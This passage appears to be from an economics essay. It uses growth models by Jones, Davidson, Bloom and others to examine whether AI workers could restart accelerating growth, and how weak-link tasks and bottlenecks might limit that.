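IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that women had 3.3 births on average in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. If the minimum is 2.1, roughly the number at which a population replaces itself, births above the minimum fell from 1.2 to 0.2, or by five sixths. With the illustrative exponents used earlier, γ = 1/2 and η = 1, that fall would have required wages to rise 36-fold.

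Other exponents would give a different multiple, and Jones could have chosen some that made births fall faster. But the minimum birth rate would still have to be lower, because more than half of all countries already have fewer than 2.1 births per woman. In the model, population can shrink at high incomes only if that minimum is below the lowest possible death rate. According to the United Nations, a quarter of the world's people already live in a country whose population has peaked.

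Fertility has also declined in countries much poorer than Britain was when its fertility had fallen as far. Wages alone cannot explain this. Galor and Weil's mechanism might explain it if technology from abroad makes schooling worthwhile before a country is rich. Contraception or fewer child deaths might also explain it.

It is too early to judge the forecast for consumption. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent per person. Part of this growth came from poor countries such as China catching up with rich ones, a process that a model of a single world economy leaves out. In the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, Roodman finds that income per person has grown at a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. The US record shows little sign that growth will keep accelerating for another century.

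The error in the birth equation also affects this forecast, because the extra people would have produced ideas. With 10.2 billion people instead of 25.8 billion, and the same innovation share and stock of ideas, Jones's idea equation gives half as many new ideas per period in 2100. Less crowding would at first offset part of the loss by raising output per worker 36 percent for any given stock of ideas.

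Growth should also peak sooner. With Jones's values, the growth rate of ideas rises only while the number of people looking for ideas grows at least two thirds as fast as ideas do. If ideas grow by 1.5 percent a year, the number of searchers has to grow by at least 1 percent. World population growth is now about 1 percent and falling, so if the share of people looking for ideas stayed constant, the growth rate of ideas would peak around now, a century before the date Jones gave for the peak in consumption growth. Only a rising share could postpone the peak.

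The forecast might be wrong even with the right number of people searching for ideas. Jones's parameter values imply much faster American productivity growth since the 1930s than Bloom and colleagues recorded, so the idea equation probably makes new ideas too easy to find in a modern economy.

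## Whether the same equations predict a takeoff driven by AI

If population stops growing, the growth of ideas in Jones's model gradually fades. Davidson cites a projection from a model of the same type in which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45 percent a year until 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth. But the equations would still apply if machines could search for ideas as people do, and growth would then depend on how many machines an economy could build.

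Davidson's 2021 report sets out this argument in full. Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating after about 1880 because, with the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more people. If robots could do any job for less than a human worker costs, anyone with money could add to the labour supply by buying them. Higher output would then lead to more workers, as it did before 1880, so Davidson's default expectation is that growth would accelerate again. The report asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, about ten times as fast as now, and calls this explosive growth.

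### Replacing people with machines

Jones's equations need only small changes to describe this economy. Let M be the number of machines, each of which can do anything a person can do and costs one unit of output. People spend a constant fraction s of output on new machines, and a constant fraction π of machines search for ideas. Leaving out wear and the small loss of machines to research, output is A^σ × M^β × T^(1 − β), and the two stocks grow as follows:

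growth of machines = s × A^σ × (T ÷ M)^(1 − β)

growth of ideas = δ × (πM)^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ).

To see whether growth accelerates, follow an extra 1 percent of machines once round the loop. They find more ideas, and the growth of ideas stays above its old rate until the stock is λ ÷ (1 − φ) percent larger than it would have been. Each extra 1 percent of ideas raises output per machine, which pays for more machines until crowding on the land has used up the gain. By then there are σ ÷ (1 − β) percent more of them. One trip round the loop therefore turns 1 percent more machines into

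λσ ÷ ((1 − φ) × (1 − β)) percent more machines.

This number is the loop gain. If it is above one, each trip adds more than the last, and growth accelerates. The condition is

λσ > (1 − φ) × (1 − β),

and dividing both sides by 1 − φ shows that it is the same as a positive θ, the condition for accelerating population growth before 1800.

*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) gives a proof for a closely related economy in which human labour, instead of land, is the fixed input. In that economy, output becomes infinite at a finite date if the gain is above one, and wear on machines cannot prevent this once the stocks are large enough. If the gain is exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate. Jones had published a faulty proof with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2019. The economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro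 later produced the cleaner proof that appears in the 2026 note.

The next table gives the gain for several estimates of how productive research is and for two land shares, Jones's one third and a round figure of one twentieth for a modern economy. American farmland, at a rent of 5 percent of its value, earned less than half a percent of output in 1990, so a twentieth leaves room for urban land, minerals and energy.

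| Estimate | λσ ÷ (1 − φ) | Gain with a land share of 1/3 | Gain with a land share of 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 2.0 | 6 | 40 |
| Jones | 1.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Bloom and colleagues, appendix, faster wage growth | 0.40 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Bloom and colleagues, published estimate | 0.32 | 0.97 | 6.5 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5 |

With Jones's values, growth accelerates at either land share. With the last two estimates, machines could not have started an acceleration on a medieval farm, but they could in an economy that depends as little on land as a modern one does. The move away from land, which is central to Hansen and Prescott's account of the first takeoff, therefore makes a second one much easier.

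Davidson considers the objection that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because ideas became much harder to find, not because families became smaller. In that case, AI workers might not restart the acceleration. Davidson replies that in various growth models, growth would have accelerated despite the steep diminishing returns if population had kept responding to output. The right-hand column of the table is consistent with this.

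However, it assumes that land's share of output stays at 5 percent no matter how many machines there are. If machines multiplied a thousandfold while the supply of ore, building sites and places for power stations stayed the same, the owners of those resources might collect a growing share of output. Under Bloom and colleagues' published estimate, the acceleration would end when that share reached 32 percent.

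### Why the condition does not set the speed

Neither s nor δ appears in the condition. If building every machine and finding every idea took twice as long, the economy would go through the same stages at half the speed, with the same loop gain. The gain determines whether growth accelerates, and the date depends on how fast the two stocks are growing initially.

The equations can be used to work out how much time is left. When the gain is above one, both growth rates eventually rise in inverse proportion to t, the years left until output becomes infinite. Write them as a ÷ t for machines and b ÷ t for ideas. The equations for the two stocks then require

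1 = σb − (1 − β) × a and 1 = λa − (1 − φ) × b,

and output grows at (1 + a) ÷ t. For the published estimate of Bloom and colleagues and a land share of a twentieth, a is 4.9, so the years left are 5.9 divided by the growth rate of output. The table gives the results for three sets of values, all with that land share.

| Values | Loop gain | Years left when output grows 3% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
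|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 30 | 102 | 31 | 10 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 6.5 | 195 | 59 | 20 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 5 | 235 | 71 | 24 |

The highest gain is six times the lowest, but the longest wait for explosive growth is little more than twice the shortest. The starting growth rate affects the wait more than the gain does. An economy that easily meets the condition and grows by 3 percent a year can still be most of a century away from explosive growth.

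The starting growth rate depends mainly on what an AI worker costs. If one costs five times what it produces in a year, and people spend a fifth of output on buying more, the number of AI workers grows by 4 percent a year, before subtracting those that wear out. If one costs half of what it produces in a year, the number grows by 40 percent a year. By comparison, world population never grew much faster than 2 percent a year.

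*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies a related limit, the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop in which AI systems help design their successors. If designing and training a new system always takes three months, only four generations fit into a year, so capabilities stay finite at every date, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If instead the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement per generation would add up to infinity.

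Something must stop the generation time from shrinking to zero, such as the time needed to make chips or run experiments. The essay concludes that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when that limit is reached. Equations like those above leave out the limit because they treat every new idea and machine as being in use immediately. The dates at which they reach infinity are best read as the latest time by which they must fail, and they may describe the economy well for decades before that.

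### Research in several fields at once

The models so far have a single stock of ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop between fields of research, while an economic loop runs from higher output to more spending on research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

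In a simple example with two fields, software and chips, the amount of AI labour available for research is the number of chips, multiplied by how good each one is and by how efficiently the software uses it. If the number and quality of chips stay fixed, only better software can add AI labour. More efficient software means more AI researchers, who then improve the software. This loop accelerates only if λ ÷ (1 − φ) is above one for software research. That is a much stricter condition than when people can buy more machines, where the ratio only has to exceed land's share. None of the modern estimates for the whole economy is above one, though software may be an easier field than most.

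Automating a little research in a field with high returns can make up for low returns in another field. Suppose the ratio for software is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration. Software research then cannot sustain an acceleration, even if AI does all of it. Now suppose AI also does 5 percent of chip research, and that this 5 percent responds to the amount of AI labour. Bloom and colleagues' D of 0.2 for chips gives a ratio of 5, so chips add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the loop gain. The total is 1.05, and growth accelerates.

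Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years.

The six-year wait depends on more than meeting the condition. In the two-field example, a gain of 1.05 also meets it, but growth would speed up very slowly. Even if software efficiency and chip quality were already accelerating together, with efficiency growing by 100 percent a year, the infinite date would be about 90 years away. A short wait needs a loop well above the threshold, fast progress at the start, or both. The simulation is calibrated to AI, which improves much faster than the economy as a whole, so it starts with an advantage that no Stone Age economy had.

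Trammell and Korinek review economic models of AI that can do essentially all work. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not produce it without automated production. Research alone has to overcome diminishing returns with a fixed stock of equipment, whereas an economy that can also build more equipment has a second source of AI labour.

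### The tasks that remain

All these results assume that machines can do every task, or that more of one task can make up for too little of another. In Jones's note, for example, machines do only a fraction of the tasks in production and research, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so enough automated work can make up for any shortage of human work. If machines do half the tasks in both and φ is also one half, growth still explodes as long as σ is above one half.

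The main objection to an AI takeoff is that doing more of the automated tasks can't easily make up for the tasks people still do. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese instantly but a person still has to assemble the cheese sandwiches, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works.

Consider an economy in which nine tenths of spending goes to tasks that AI can do and one tenth to tasks that only people can do. If the elasticity between the two groups is one half,

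output = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ x + 0.1 ÷ y),

where x is the amount of AI work and y the amount of human-only work, both measured relative to today. Doubling x raises output by 82 percent. A hundredfold increase in x raises it 9.2-fold, and no amount can raise it more than tenfold. By the time x has grown a hundredfold, 92 percent of spending goes to the tasks that only people can do, because AI's work has become so cheap.

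Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If free and unlimited AI takes over some tasks and the amount of other work stays the same, then

highest possible output ÷ present output = (1 ÷ share of spending on other tasks)^(ε ÷ (1 − ε)),

where ε is the elasticity between tasks. They use 0.3 as their main value. The table applies the formula to their examples of software and all work done with the mind, and to two cases of nearly complete automation.

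| Tasks that become free and unlimited | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, 1/3 of spending | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but 1/10 of spending | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All but 1/20 of spending | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links, because the least plentiful essential task limits the whole. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) retells his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty seal was enough to destroy in 1986, although most of its other parts worked. Jones also points out that the computing power on a desk today is about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. People have not become 100 million times more productive, and the American economy has kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

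Jones and Tonetti also report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them. The falling share suggests an elasticity below one, as in the example above.

The ceilings in the table are lower than they would be in practice, because people whose work AI took over could move to the remaining tasks. Suppose that, in the economy with an elasticity of one half, people did all the work at first and were equally good at every task. A tenth of them would do the tasks AI cannot do. If everyone else joined them, ten times as much of that work would get done, and output could rise up to a hundredfold, which is still a finite limit but much higher than the table's.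 Not every programmer can become a nurse or an electrician, so the true limit lies between the two.

#### How slowly a growth explosion can start

Jones and Tonetti also use American historical data to measure how automation raises growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the gain from automation comes from shifting tasks to these faster-improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023.

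Jones and Tonetti then build a model in which the same automation speeds up both production and research, and use it to simulate future growth. They set λ to one and φ to −2, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate. One run continues the pattern of the whole business sector, while in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. The figures come from their preliminary draft of March 2026 and apply to the case in which the share of tasks done by humans shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

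| | Business sector continued | Computer industry everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Returns to scale over time, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Income growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Income growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| End of the process | Growth of 19% a year | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

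Φ plays the same role as the loop gain. The first run falls just short of explosive growth but heads toward growth of 19 percent a year. Even so, income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. The second run passes the threshold for explosive growth by a wide margin but still takes about 40 years to explode. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth in either run eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work. For about 75 years of the first run, nobody could tell from growth rates which of these futures lay ahead.

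These runs depend on uncertain historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 150 essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the resulting rate of automation is double the true rate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people in the business sector drops from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based mainly on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. Those estimates should be an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks, but they come from a time when few machines could do cognitive work.

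### Whether the bottlenecks would last

The size of the bottleneck depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and this is where Jones and Tonetti's critics disagree with them most. In their model, when the division of income between capital and labour is stable,

growth of income per person = improvement in people's own work + x ÷ (1 − ε),

where x now stands for the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 percent for American business since 1950 and about 4 percent for the computer industry. With ε at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year would require an x of about 21 percent. In other words, machines would have to take over a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, about twelve times the historical rate.

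Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti's paper, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much sooner than they do. In the version of the paper it discusses, growth reaches only 13 percent by then, even in the fastest scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's equations, which also produce an explosion when no human tasks remain. The two papers differ mainly in how quickly they assume the remaining tasks are automated.

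Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth would not accelerate until machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers invert matrices quickly, for example, but people still decide which ones to invert. The same was true of the proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, where Jones chose the problem and the AI solved it. But choosing problems is also a task, and nothing in the equations prevents AI from taking it over.

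Davidson also replied in 2021 that firms might reorganise their work to avoid a task that AI cannot do, as a sandwich shop could sell bread and cheese separately. He argued that removing bottlenecks would bring enormous rewards, and that only one country would need to do it. China's economy grew by 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, about a third of the 30 percent rate, although it did so partly by adopting technology from richer countries. But some customers may always want a person, such as a carer, and governments may restrict the use of AI. Moving materials and running physical experiments also take time. Davidson, who had spent little time on the question, thought it less than 50 percent likely that some bottleneck would prevent growth of 30 percent.

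Recent growth figures cannot show whether a takeoff driven by AI is coming. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven signs of an approaching explosion in growth, such as a rising share of income going to capital, and looked for them in American data. Five were absent, and the other two were changing so slowly that they implied an explosion in about 2100. But the data ended in 2014, before AI could do much cognitive work. In Jones and Tonetti's model runs, growth can also rise very slowly for decades before it explodes.

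### What each view of the Industrial Revolution implies

Anyone who thinks population and ideas were enough to cause the first takeoff has the strongest reason to expect a second, because with AI, higher output would again produce more workers. But this leaves the timing largely uncertain, since Jones, in his recent work, accepts the condition for explosive growth and still expects growth to accelerate slowly.

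Extrapolating the historical curve is a poor way to predict when explosive growth will begin. Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of explosive growth and got a median of 2043. But models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7 percent a year. Davidson's alternative, which starts from actual recent growth and keeps the historical tendency to accelerate, puts explosive growth about 40 years later. Neither calculation uses any information about AI. If the demographic transition broke the feedback loop between population and ideas, the date depends on when AI restores it, which can't be inferred from past output.

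In Hansen and Prescott's terms, AI could provide a third process that needs hardly any labour. Suppose one unit of capital, working without people, produces R units of output a year and costs r to rent. Firms will use this process once R exceeds r, whatever the wage. The return on capital stays roughly constant in a modern economy, so steady improvement in R would eventually make the process profitable, as steady improvement did for the landless process. As before, the conclusion depends on the improvement continuing.

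Their equations also give a rough idea of growth after the switch. In the landless process, income grows in the long run at

growth of S ÷ (1 − α),

where S is the productivity of the process and α the weight of capital. With S growing by 1.2 percent a year and α at 0.4, that is 2 percent a year. If AI raised α to 0.95 and S grew no faster than before, long-run growth would be 24 percent a year. This is Trammell and Korinek's point about automating production without automating research. It would be one more change in how people produce goods, followed by a higher but limited growth rate.

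If capital grew by 3 percent a year when the switch happened, its growth would take roughly 160 years to reach 12 percent, ignoring depreciation. Growth would speed up sooner if AI immediately made machines much more productive. Labour might then lose importance, as land did after the first switch. Trammell and Korinek conclude that labour's share of income would fall but that wages could rise or fall, partly because output would be growing so fast.

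The view that education and family size were decisive has no clear implication for a takeoff driven by AI. If machines took over the work of adapting to new methods, parents in Galor and Weil's model might have less reason to educate their children, and the mechanism could weaken or reverse. The model doesn't specify who would buy the machines or how many.

Lagerlöf's version shows how much predictions about AI can depend on details that mattered little for the first takeoff. It puts a ceiling on how much population can speed up technology, so if AI workers counted as population, adding a billion of them to a modern economy would not speed up technology at all. Without the ceiling, technology would grow at a rate proportional to the number of workers, and growth would accelerate for as long as people kept building machines. Lagerlöf included the ceiling to make modern growth constant, so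 it isn't evidence about whether AI would accelerate growth.

Some people see the Industrial Revolution as a single break in the trend, not the result of a feedback loop that AI could restart. Davidson argues that they still cannot rule out another break unless they can explain why such breaks happened before and will not happen again. In 1400, growth of 0.3 percent a year had no precedent, and neither did growth of 3 percent around 1900. This is a reason not to dismiss a third increase, but two examples provide little basis for estimating its probability. In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent, an estimate that also relied on growth models and forecasts of AI.
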